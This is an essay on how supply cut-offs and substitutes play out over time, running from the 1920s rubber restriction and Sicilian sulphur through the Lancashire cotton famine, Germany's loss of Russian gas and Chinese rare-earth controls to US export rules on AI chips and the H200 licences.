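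The spike gave buyers a reason to look elsewhere. The historian Silvano Wueschner describes how Herbert Hoover, then the US commerce secretary, campaigned against the scheme and encouraged new rubber sources under American control. The British colonial secretary, Leo Amery, told Parliament in 1925 that both the area and the output of Dutch rubber had grown, "especially from native sources" (Hansard, 1925). Two years later he still saw no reason to expect long-run damage to British interests, according to Hansard's *Rubber output restriction*. But Britain had lost much of its market share by the time it ended the scheme in November 1928.

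The Stevenson scheme supports the strict claim better than the other two cases do. Britain's initial share would have made it a powerful seller in the dominant-firm model, but its rivals could expand easily. Britain couldn't cut down trees in a Dutch colony, and buying out the growers would have meant dealing with tens of thousands of families. Even so, the scheme didn't fail at once, and for a few years it helped produce some very high prices, especially when demand rose faster than anyone could tap or plant trees.

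### The agreement of 1934

The remaining option was to bring the Dutch in. An attempt failed in March 1932. By then, free competition and the American depression had driven prices down further, according to The Spectator's *Rubber Restriction Fails* (1932). On 7 May 1934, Britain, India, the Netherlands, France and Siam (now Thailand) signed an agreement to regulate production and exports. The committee that ran it represented 98 per cent of the world's rubber producers, according to Time. The committee allowed each territory to export its full basic quota in June and July, then cut this in steps to 70 per cent by December, as the Evening Star's *Rubber Supplies* (1934) reported.

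The Dutch government now had to restrain its own smallholders. In 1936 Palembang and Jambi, two districts of Sumatra, had about 182,000 growers with some 225 million rubber trees. The Dutch had destroyed 65,000 clove trees in 1625, roughly the number of rubber trees that sixty Palembang growers owned. Officials taxed exports, which spared them from inspecting every farm. Nearly all the smallholdings lay close to a river, and the rubber had to pass through a port, so officials could collect the tax there even though growing was dispersed. The tax reduced what smallholders received for their rubber.

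The government also banned new planting. Purwanto writes that expansion almost stopped, but doubts that the ban was the reason, because officials couldn't really prevent people from planting and growers had already lost interest. Exports from the main smallholder districts remained high.

With nearly all producers enlisted, the committee controlled supply much better than Britain had alone, but it still couldn't control demand. In the spring of 1937 the price passed 25 American cents a pound for the first time since 1929, and the committee raised the quota for the second half of the year to 90 per cent. Consumption then fell by about a quarter, and the price dropped to 14 cents.

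Britain also had to accept the Dutch growers as permanent rivals. The agreement limited planting in Malaya too, and acreage there hardly grew. By 1941 the Dutch East Indies produced more rubber than Malaya, according to the Economic History of Malaya's *The evolving political economy of Malaya's rubber development*. The agreement counts against the strict claim, since governments restricted exports from hundreds of thousands of independent growers. But a committee of governments now controlled supply, and Britain could use that control only with Dutch consent.

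## Substitutes that appear after supply is cut

When Britain restricted rubber, growers outside the scheme could tap their existing trees harder within weeks but had to wait five or six years to tap new ones. Buyers who lose a supply also adjust in stages, some taking days and others decades. A cut-off that hurts badly in its first month may therefore hardly matter ten years later.

### From saving to inventing

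If the spring owner closes his spring to the whole village just before the autumn catch, families start with the salt in their cupboards and stretch it by reusing brine. Next they give up the uses that matter least, perhaps curing hides, and keep what is left for fish. Then they switch suppliers, walking to the lake for salt. By the following year, some have changed how they preserve food by building a smokehouse. Eventually somebody may invent something, such as a drying rack that works in a damp autumn.

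The stages overlap, but the later ones usually cost more to begin and replace more of the input. Stocks don't replace any of the input, but they give users time to reach the next stage. A village with six weeks' supply of salt won't run out if a substitute arrives in five weeks, but will go without for two weeks if it takes eight.

The elasticity of substitution therefore rises with time. Energy is a heavily studied example. *A Meta-Analysis on the Price Elasticity of Energy Demand* (Labandeira, Labeaga and López-Otero, 2017) pooled several hundred studies and found that a 1 per cent rise in price cuts energy use by about 0.2 per cent in the short term and 0.6 per cent in the long term.

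Someone still has to put in the work for the slower stages. Lakeshore salt leaves a family six days a year worse off than free spring salt. If a smokehouse took 20 days to build and cut that loss to one day a year, the family would recover the building time in four years. A family that expected the owner to reopen the spring next autumn wouldn't build one. The owner can therefore hold back a substitute by reopening the spring now and then.

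### Essential uses and replaceable goods

The economist Mancur Olson argued that countries under blockade can adapt far better than planners expect. His book *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963) is a history of Britain's food supply in the Napoleonic War and the two world wars. Olson thought it was a mistake to call a good essential because people use it for something essential, as planners tend to do. A country has to feed itself, but it seldom needs any particular food, and it can save what remains of a scarce good for its most important uses.

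Before the First World War Britain imported about four-fifths of its wheat. In December 1916 Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the German naval staff, calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. U-boats passed that figure in the spring of 1917, but Britain kept fighting. Farmers ploughed up pasture to grow grain, because an acre of grain feeds more people than an acre of grass for cattle. Millers raised the share of each grain that they turned into flour from about 70 per cent to about 90, and bakers added barley and potatoes. We don't know how long substitution would have fed the country without convoys, which also reduced the sinkings.

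The bombing of Germany in the Second World War, which Olson also studied, includes one case where substitutes appeared and one where they didn't. In 1943 American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt because nearly every machine needed bearings. German firms used up stocks, redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings and moved production elsewhere. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey found that the attacks had no measurable effect on essential war production. From May 1944 the bombers attacked the plants that made fuel from coal, which was Germany's substitute for the oil it couldn't import. According to the same survey, those plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Germany had no other large source, and its aircraft couldn't fly on anything else.

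New engines or new fuel plants might eventually have solved the problem, but the war ended first. Olson's argument concerns a country that keeps part of its supply and has time to rearrange the rest, so it applies much less to one that loses nearly everything at once or whose enemy needs only a year to achieve its aim.

### Sicilian sulphur and pyrites

In the 1830s Sicily had almost all of Europe's good sulphur. British manufacturers burned it to make sulphuric acid, which they needed for soda, bleach and textiles. The mines belonged to many competing owners, who dug more than they could sell. According to *The Sulphur War (1840)* (Thomson 1989), the port price of a cantar (79 kilograms) fell from as much as 45 tari, the local currency, in 1833 to about 14 in 1837. In 1838 King Ferdinand II gave a French firm, Taix-Aycard, control of the trade. The firm paid mine owners to limit their output.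 Owners could still export sulphur themselves if they paid a duty of 20 tari a cantar.

In 1839 sulphur sold in Sicily for 23 tari. Anyone exporting it outside the company therefore paid about 43 tari including the duty, roughly three times the 1837 price. Scientific American's *The Manufacture of Sulphuric Acid*, published in 1869, reports a similar increase in England, from $25 to $70 a ton. According to Thomson, Sicily exported about 44,600 tons to Britain in 1838 and 20,400 in 1839. Merchants had hoarded sulphur before the contract took effect, so British users probably covered part of the shortfall from stocks.

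Acid makers also turned to pyrites, an ore of iron and sulphur that is common in Europe. Within twelve months, inventors in England took out at least fifteen patents for making acid from it. They could move quickly because the basic method was known before 1830. Manufacturers had had little reason to use it while Sicilian sulphur was cheap. Pyrites often contained arsenic, which spoiled the acid for making products such as citric acid unless manufacturers purified it.

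Pyrites didn't end the monopoly, however. The British government claimed that the contract broke a commercial treaty, and in April 1840 its navy began hostile operations against Naples. Ferdinand cancelled the contract that summer, about two years after granting it. Most acid makers hadn't switched to pyrites by then. According to Scientific American, sulphur accounted for no more than a tenth of acid making in 1869, but for nearly all of it fifteen or twenty years earlier. Pyrites therefore won most of the market after the monopoly ended. Some ores also contained copper that manufacturers could sell, which must have helped.

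Pyrites could hold down the price of sulphur. A nineteenth-century article at Dickens Journals Online claims that Sicilian sulphur, then five to six pounds a ton, would have been enormously expensive without pyrites. That overstates the effect of pyrites, because the price in Sicily had already dropped to 10 tari by 1841, when few firms had switched to pyrites. But once manufacturers had pyrites furnaces, Ferdinand could hardly have charged 1839 prices for long. He had almost no competition when he granted the monopoly, and his high prices helped to create it.

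### The cotton famine

Lancashire's cotton mills faced a longer cut-off. In 1860 the American South supplied about three-quarters of Britain's raw cotton. When the Civil War began in 1861, many Southerners held back their crop, hoping a shortage would force Britain to recognize the Confederacy. British warehouses were full after large harvests, so this had little effect at first. The Union's blockade of Southern ports then caused a shortage. In 1862 Britain imported less than half as much cotton as in 1860, and by the end of that year nearly half a million people in the cotton districts depended on relief.

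The mills' main alternative was Indian cotton. It had shorter fibres, its seeds were harder to remove, and it arrived dirty and tightly packed. Machinery built for American cotton handled it badly. W. Walker Hanlon, in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015), examined whether the shortage led British inventors to fix these problems. He used British patent records, which sort inventions by type, to compare other textile machinery with the machines that mattered most for Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds, and the machines that open, clean and comb the fibre before spinning. A general rise in inventing during the 1860s would have increased patents in both groups.

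Patents for the machines that suited Indian cotton rose sharply, but other textile patents did not rise in the same way. Many patents are worthless, so Hanlon also checked which ones their owners paid to renew. Renewal cost £50 after three years and £100 after seven, too much for most people to spend on a useless idea. The increase also appeared among the renewed patents.

Hanlon's second test used prices. As Indian cotton became more plentiful relative to American, its relative price fell at first, as expected. If new machines made Indian cotton more useful to the mills, demand for it would grow and its relative price would recover. Hanlon found that the relative price returned to its pre-war level while Indian cotton was still unusually plentiful. Indian growers could have produced some of this recovery by sending cleaner cotton, so the patents are more direct evidence.

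In the theory Hanlon tested, the price recovers fully only if the two inputs are already fairly close substitutes, with an elasticity above 2 in the standard version. British inventors improved a poor substitute that the mills could already buy in bulk, which is easier than creating one from nothing. The improvements still came too late for the workers who lost their wages in 1862. Even so, the Confederacy failed to win recognition, and American cotton gradually regained its lead after the war.

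### Germany without Russian gas

In 2021 Russia supplied more than half of Germany's imported gas. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued about whether they could afford to stop buying it. In *What If?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) predicted that an immediate stop would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 per cent of its annual output. They assumed that Germany would have 30 per cent less gas, and that the elasticity of substitution between gas and everything else was 0.1. For oil, gas and coal together they used 0.04. They deliberately chose elasticities that were more pessimistic than most published estimates.

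Others expected much worse. The head of the chemical company BASF warned of Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War. Tom Krebs, an economist at Mannheim, estimated a loss of as much as 12 per cent, partly because he expected shortages of basic chemicals and metals to disrupt the industries that use them and then reduce consumer spending.

The constant-elasticity formula used earlier shows how reasonable people could disagree so widely. The losses in this table assume that gas is 1 per cent of national spending.

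| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost, 20 per cent less gas | Output lost, 30 per cent less gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 0.05 | 2.7 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 0.1 | 0.7 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| 0.2 | 0.4 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

An elasticity of zero would have made the loss catastrophic, but an elasticity of 0.1, though still very low, makes it manageable. For a 30 per cent cut in supply, most of the dispute is over whether the elasticity is 0.05 or 0.1, and nobody could measure it that precisely in advance.

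Russia reduced deliveries from June and stopped the main pipeline around the end of August. Between then and the following March, Germans used roughly a fifth less gas than in earlier years. Households turned down their heating, and factories burned oil instead or bought gas-intensive products such as ammonia from abroad. Output fell slightly over the winter, and the economy shrank by less than 1 per cent in 2023. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) argue in *The Power of Substitution* that events vindicated the original forecast, which Moll and Schularick had worked on.

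Mild weather explains only part of the result. Factories use little of their gas for heating, yet they cut back by about as much as households did. Germany also ended the winter with its gas stores nearly two-thirds full, compared with about a quarter a year earlier, so it could have got through a colder one.

Imports are a bigger reason for caution. Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium sent more gas, some of which had arrived by ship, and Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December. Because of these supplies, Germans had to give up about 20 per cent of their gas rather than 30. In the table, a 20 per cent cut reduces output by less than 3 per cent even at an elasticity of 0.05, so we can't infer the right elasticity from the mild outcome with much confidence. Russia's timing mattered too, because the spring forecasts assumed an immediate stop, whereas Germany spent the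 summer filling its stores, partly with Russian gas.

Substitution was also expensive. The wholesale gas price in Europe passed €300 a megawatt-hour in August 2022, compared with about €20 before the crisis. Production in energy-intensive industries fell by around a fifth and didn't recover quickly. Krebs and Isabella Weber later argued that output should be compared with its earlier trend, which puts the loss at around 4 per cent. Some of that loss must come from Germany's other troubles, such as weak demand for its exports. Russia still didn't get Germany to abandon Ukraine, and it lost most of its best market.

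### Why rare-earth restrictions worked better the second time

China has twice imposed major restrictions on rare earths, with quite different results. In 2010, when it mined more than 95 per cent of the world's supply, it cut its export quotas. That September, shipments to Japan stopped for about two months after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese patrol boats, although Beijing denied ordering an embargo. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) cites estimates that some prices rose tenfold. Users responded quickly. *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (Gholz, 2014) describes how refineries and magnet makers found ways to use less, while Chinese exporters smuggled material out or disguised it as products that the quotas didn't cover. Japan helped pay for a new supplier, Lynas, with a mine in Australia and a processing plant in Malaysia. Most prices had collapsed by 2012.

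In April 2025 China required licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within two months, carmakers in several countries, including Ford at a plant in Chicago, were stopping production lines. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to foreign affiliates of blacklisted companies. Ten days later China announced much broader rare-earth rules. At a meeting in South Korea, the two governments agreed to suspend both the US extension and the new Chinese rules for a year. China had obtained a concession on US export controls, which it did not get in 2010.

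Rare earth ore isn't especially scarce. Camba cites US government estimates of more than 200 enriched districts and about 1.8 million tons of reserves in the United States alone. The bottleneck is separating the metals from each other and making the magnets. China's 2010 quotas covered rare earths in general, including light ones such as cerium that other countries could produce fairly soon. Its 2025 licences concentrated on medium and heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. China refined nearly all of these. The licences also covered finished magnets. Officials could ask who would use each shipment, which made evasion harder than it had been under the quotas. Meanwhile, electric cars had increased demand for magnets.

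Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had about a year's supply in stock, while firms that kept only a few weeks' worth had to stop production or press their governments for help. Beijing needed the ban to hurt before the next round of negotiations, even if it would no longer hurt by 2035.

Camba argues that China's restrictions are a "single-use weapon", because high prices and frightened governments create new suppliers. He lists projects in Canada, Australia, Norway and Japan that could considerably reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s. He also notes that China's own magnet makers face shortages and higher prices when restrictions lead traders to hold back material. The argument is sensible about the long run, but China used this weapon in 2010 and was able to use it again fifteen years later. By then Japan had, by most estimates, cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90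 per cent to about 60, yet it still depended on China for almost all of its heavy rare earths. In January 2026 China put pressure on Japan again, this time by banning sales of goods with military uses to the Japanese armed forces.

The low prices that returned after 2011 explain much of the delay. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015 after cheap supply returned. To avoid a repeat, the US Defense Department agreed in July 2025 to guarantee the mine's new owner, MP Materials, a minimum price for ten years. The Takshashila Institution's *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on whether the affected states can stay aligned with each other, and with their own companies, long enough to build alternatives. They have to keep paying for those alternatives even in years when Chinese supplies are cheap and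 plentiful.

### Whether export controls make the target more inventive

The examples so far cover whole industries, where the effect of a cut-off is hard to separate from other changes. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms affected by a US rule with similar firms that were not, before and after 2007. That year the United States began to require licences for exporting to China a list of goods that could help its military. A draft of the rule had covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after a review. The affected firms had imported products in the 59 controlled categories, while the comparison firms had imported only the dropped ones. The main sample has about 10,400 firms and covers most years from 2000 to 2013.

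The rule did reduce imports. Compared with the other group, affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90 per cent of their earlier average. Imports of these goods from all countries together fell by 55 per cent, so other foreign suppliers didn't fill the gap. Meanwhile the affected firms increased several measures of innovation:

- **Research and development (R&D) spending** rose by 49 per cent.
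- **Patent applications** rose by 41 per cent overall, and by 65 per cent in technologies related to the controlled goods.
- **Active inventors**, meaning people named on at least one of the firm's applications that year, rose by 30 per cent.

The chance that a firm did any R&D rose by only 3.6 percentage points. Sales fell by about 3 per cent, so the extra research didn't fully protect the affected firms.

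The headline estimates are less certain than they appear. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, patents still rose, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. A third method gave effects of similar size but with much less certainty, probably because it could use far fewer firms. The most serious problem is that American officials kept a product on the list partly because it had military uses and was hard to get elsewhere, and Beijing may have subsidised the same products under the large programme to promote domestic technology that it launched in 2006. If so, some of the extra patents would have appeared without the American rule. Checks for ownership, competition and trade policy wouldn't rule that out.

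The study also finds that related patent applications by Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods rose by 361 per cent, but from almost nothing. The increase is about 0.07 applications per firm per year, or one extra application a year for every 14 suppliers. The researchers could identify these suppliers only from 2014 tax invoices, so the sample omits companies that tried to replace the American goods and failed before then. The study leaves open whether any of this innovation lasted or made firms more productive, but it cites Juhász's 2018 study of Napoleonic France, where protection from British competition during the blockade led to lasting growth in mechanized cotton spinning.

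A second line of research uses what executives say on earnings calls. Clayton and colleagues also used language models to record whether a firm said it was raising R&D because of export controls. In their March 2026 results, based on 1,937 observations, targeted Chinese firms were about 25 percentage points more likely to report this than other Chinese firms, while being a target made almost no difference for firms elsewhere. *Discussion* (Pflueger 2026) shows a later table with 4,573 observations, where the differences are about 34 points for Chinese firms and 19 for others. Both versions show a response among Chinese firms, but the later figures no longer suggest that only Chinese firms respond.

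Chinese executives have a reason to exaggerate, because Beijing rewards companies that promise self-reliance. Clayton and colleagues found similar patterns in reports by outside analysts, which makes pure boasting less likely, though analysts get much of their information from the companies. In the most recent results, the firms' reasons for extra research include building the blocked technology, redesigning products to avoid it, and selling to other Chinese firms that now want a local supplier. Only building the blocked technology necessarily creates a direct replacement.

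Firms also changed suppliers. An earlier version of the paper reports that Chinese technology companies bought some chips from Samsung in South Korea and from other East Asian countries, while investing in domestic alternatives. Jesse Schreger, a co-author, made the same point to the Financial Times, according to Columbia Business School's *Which Chokepoint Wins in a Game of Geoeconomic Top Trumps?* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds* summarizes research reporting that targeted Chinese firms quickly found new domestic suppliers and bought more from non-U.S. foreign companies, many of them in countries allied with the United States.

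This need not conflict with the 55 per cent fall in imports after 2007, because a firm can find a new supplier and still buy less, or buy something worse. The newer controls also often name particular companies, whereas the 2007 rule covered products with military uses. Washington can persuade allies to join a restriction, as it did the Dutch with lithography machines, but it cannot do this with a supplier inside China.

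## Where AI chip production is concentrated and what the export rules restrict

Only ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, so the US government had to persuade just the Dutch government to keep them from China. Other stages of AI chip production have more suppliers, and new companies can enter some of those stages much faster.

### From lithography machines to data centres

ASML's most advanced machines print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Nikon and Canon of Japan sell machines for coarser circuits. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use them in mass production until about 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

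A factory also needs machines to deposit thin layers of material, etch patterns into them and inspect the results. The leading makers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites industry figures for 2024 that give the United States 41 per cent of the value added in chipmaking equipment, including lithography, and Europe and Japan 24 per cent each. The United States alone is far below the 90 per cent share that Fishman looks for in a chokepoint, but with these allies it has 89 per cent.

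Tools vary widely around that average. The Chinese firm AMEC, founded in 2004, was supplying etching machines to some of the world's most advanced factories within about fifteen years. Chinese firms are much further behind in inspection tools, which etching machines can't replace.

The next stage is fabrication. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other companies, took about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 and makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. Only Samsung and Intel come close to its technology. TSMC took from 2021 to late 2024 to build a factory in Arizona and start volume production there, using a process it already knew. A newcomer would also have to learn the process, and a Chinese one would have to do so without EUV machines.

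Three firms make almost all high-bandwidth memory. In 2025 SK Hynix of South Korea had more than half of sales, and Samsung and the American firm Micron shared most of the rest. Samsung had led the wider memory business for decades, yet it reportedly did not pass Nvidia's tests for one recent version until about a year after SK Hynix began mass-producing that version. China's main contender, CXMT, was still several years behind the leaders in 2025.

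Companies can enter chip design more quickly. Google began using its first AI chip in 2015, about fifteen months after starting the project. By the end of 2025, according to Stanford University figures cited by the American Action Forum, Nvidia's chips provided 67 per cent of the world's AI compute, Google's 18 per cent and Amazon's 11 per cent. The remaining 4 per cent came from all other companies, including China's Huawei, whose share was growing. Fishman's figure for Nvidia is higher, at 85 per cent, presumably because it counts sales, and Google and Amazon use most of their chips themselves. Google and Amazon both depend on outside factories to make their chips, so their success doesn't show that a designer without access to TSMC could do the same.

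Data centres are the quickest stage to enter for anyone who can get chips and electricity. Elon Musk's xAI had 100,000 Nvidia GPUs running in a former factory in Memphis in 2024, about four months after work on the site began. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received just over 60 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, but many smaller operators also rent out AI chips.

The United States restricts sales of both lithography machines and finished chips. Controls take longest to do damage when they target the stages of production that are hardest to replace. A country that can't buy new lithography machines can keep using the ones it has, so it suffers mainly when it tries to expand production or print finer circuits. Restrictions on finished chips affect a country as soon as its developers need more of them, but it may also find another supplier sooner.

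### How the rules define a restricted chip

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the United States claims authority over them because their makers use American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides who needs a licence. It mostly defines restricted chips by what they can do, since a manufacturer could easily rename a banned product.

The main measure in the export rules is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Without multiplying by length, a chip's score would depend on which length the tester chose.

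The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the current limits on chip exports to China. Officials review an export license application case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Otherwise, they presume the application should be denied.

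| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Licence review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The limit of 21,000 is just above AMD's chip, which the rule names as an example of what it covers. Officials seem to have chosen the products first and then set the limit to fit them. In earlier years, the government set the limits first and Nvidia designed products to fit under them.

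### From the 2022 controls to the H200 licences

The main changes came in this order:

- October 2022: the Bureau restricted chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections.
- October 2023: the Bureau dropped the connection test, which brought those versions under control. It added a test of performance for a given chip area, so that companies couldn't avoid the limit by selling several small, powerful chips in place of a large one. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under a limit of 2,400.
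- December 2024: the Bureau restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, which Chinese chip designers had been buying from abroad.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. In May the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule.
- April to August 2025: Washington required licences for the H20, which stopped its sale, then reversed itself in July. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.
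- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to China, with a 25 per cent fee for the government, and the Bureau changed its licensing rule to allow it.
- November 2026: the Bureau extended the controls to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule also formally removed most of the diffusion rule.

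Under the H200 licences, an exporter must show that its sales to China won't delay American orders, and total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American users have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. Tang and Tran (2026) explain in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that sending the chips through the United States for testing also lets the government collect its 25 per cent as a tariff.

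### How many H200s reached China

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the rule would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. Far fewer reached China, largely because Beijing also restricted them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the U.S. approved more than 879,000. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and include AMD's chips. The records label them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). No H200s had arrived in China by May, and in July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were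 very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

Beijing had already discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing tied some H200 approvals to purchases of Chinese chips in a 70:30 ratio. In July 2026 officials reportedly told leading companies that they could buy limited quantities of the H200 for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for inference. TikTok's owner ByteDance and the internet company Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

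About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by November, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which relies on two anonymous sources. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The two governments' rules may help explain why the chips were in Hong Kong. Beijing wanted most of them kept off the mainland, and American officials still presumed against exports to Chinese companies in third countries. Hong Kong satisfies both because it is off the mainland but American export rules treat it as part of China.

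Nvidia's accounts fit poorly with a stockpile that large. For the three months to 25 October, the company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, which include the H200. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted chips that buyers couldn't collect, or the reported figure for the stockpile may be too high. Either way, the number in use on the mainland was probably in the tens of thousands. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Nvidia said on 17 November it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, without giving a reason.

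Chinese companies clearly wanted more H200s. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of them, roughly three times the price a year earlier. American control doesn't explain the whole shortage, because Beijing was turning away chips that Washington had approved, apparently to encourage the development of domestic substitutes.

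### What officials want the controls to achieve

When the Bureau introduced the controls in 2022, it said it wanted to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced chips and build supercomputers for military use, which is closest to denial. Jake Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead is closer to delay. The January 2026 rule has a more modest aim. Its conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", which even a small US lead would satisfy.

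Other officials want China to keep depending on American chips. When the Bureau of Industry and Security opened H200 licensing, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) combines both approaches. In it, the Bureau promises to promote American technology around the world and to keep sensitive technology from those who threaten national security. Tang and Tran complain that Washington has never decided whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely shape the conditions under which it develops.

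H200s stuck in Hong Kong serve a policy of denying China chips but work against a policy of making China dependent on them, since China can't come to rely on chips it won't let in. Tang and Tran expected this in February 2026, when they wrote that Beijing was likely to use the H200 as a temporary bridge while Chinese production grew.

A policy of delay depends on how far the permitted chips lag behind the restricted ones. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the change in policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. They also find that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the first gap equals about six and a half years of progress and the second about two and a half. This is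 only a rough guide to the delay, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

The American Action Forum thinks delay is the realistic aim. It says that during the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on technology sales to communist countries, which delayed those countries but didn't stop them from acquiring the technology.

### Smuggled chips and the bills before Congress

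Nobody knows how many restricted chips reach China illegally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion in restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, or about 130,000 a year at the same pace. This is close to the median estimate, but it does little to narrow the range because it is based on a minimum for a period when buyers had lost their main legal supply.

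The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a more recent study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips. Even if that is right, the patterns don't show how many chips the developers used. They also don't show that anyone smuggled the chips, because Chinese companies could have rented them abroad.

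Smuggling is a failure of enforcement that gives the buyer the controlled product itself rather than a substitute. Better policing of American exports could stop smuggling, but it wouldn't stop Huawei from selling its own chips. Smugglers also depend on Nvidia to keep making the chips they sell. Smuggled chips and Huawei's chips both give Chinese developers compute, so an estimate of how much the controls hurt China has to include both.

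In early December 2026 three bills to tighten the controls were close to passing as part of the annual defence package, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They address different parts of the problem:

- The Chip Security Act concerns leaks. It would require exported AI chips to have a means of tracking their location or checking inventories.
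- The AI Overwatch Act would bar legal sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and also covers remote access.
- The Match Act would make it harder for China to produce a substitute, by restricting the chipmaking tools that companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell there.

The Match Act would require American officials to negotiate with allies first, then direct the administration to impose controls on foreign companies. ASML still expected about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch have more to lose from a complete cut-off than Nvidia, which has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Lawmakers also softened a ban on servicing machines that Chinese factories already own, so companies could still service them with American permission.

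## Older and Chinese-made chips as substitutes for the best chips

Whatever happens to the Match Act, Chinese factories already make some AI chips, and Chinese companies own many older Nvidia chips. The number of these a developer needs to replace Nvidia's best chips depends on the task, because a chip that nearly matches the best one at some tasks can fall far behind at others.

### What makes one chip replace another

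Calculation speed matters most for training, which consists largely of multiplications. Chips work faster on shorter numbers only if they have circuits for them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports that Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, lacks built-in support for an 8-bit format that newer Nvidia chips run at twice their 16-bit speed.

An old chip is a better substitute in work that depends mainly on memory than in work that depends mainly on calculation speed. The size of a chip's memory determines how much of a model fits on it. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory size and bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 years on Nvidia's best data-centre chips, while calculation speed doubled every 1.43 years. At those rates, the best chip of five years ago has about a third of the newest one's bandwidth but only about an eleventh of its calculation speed.

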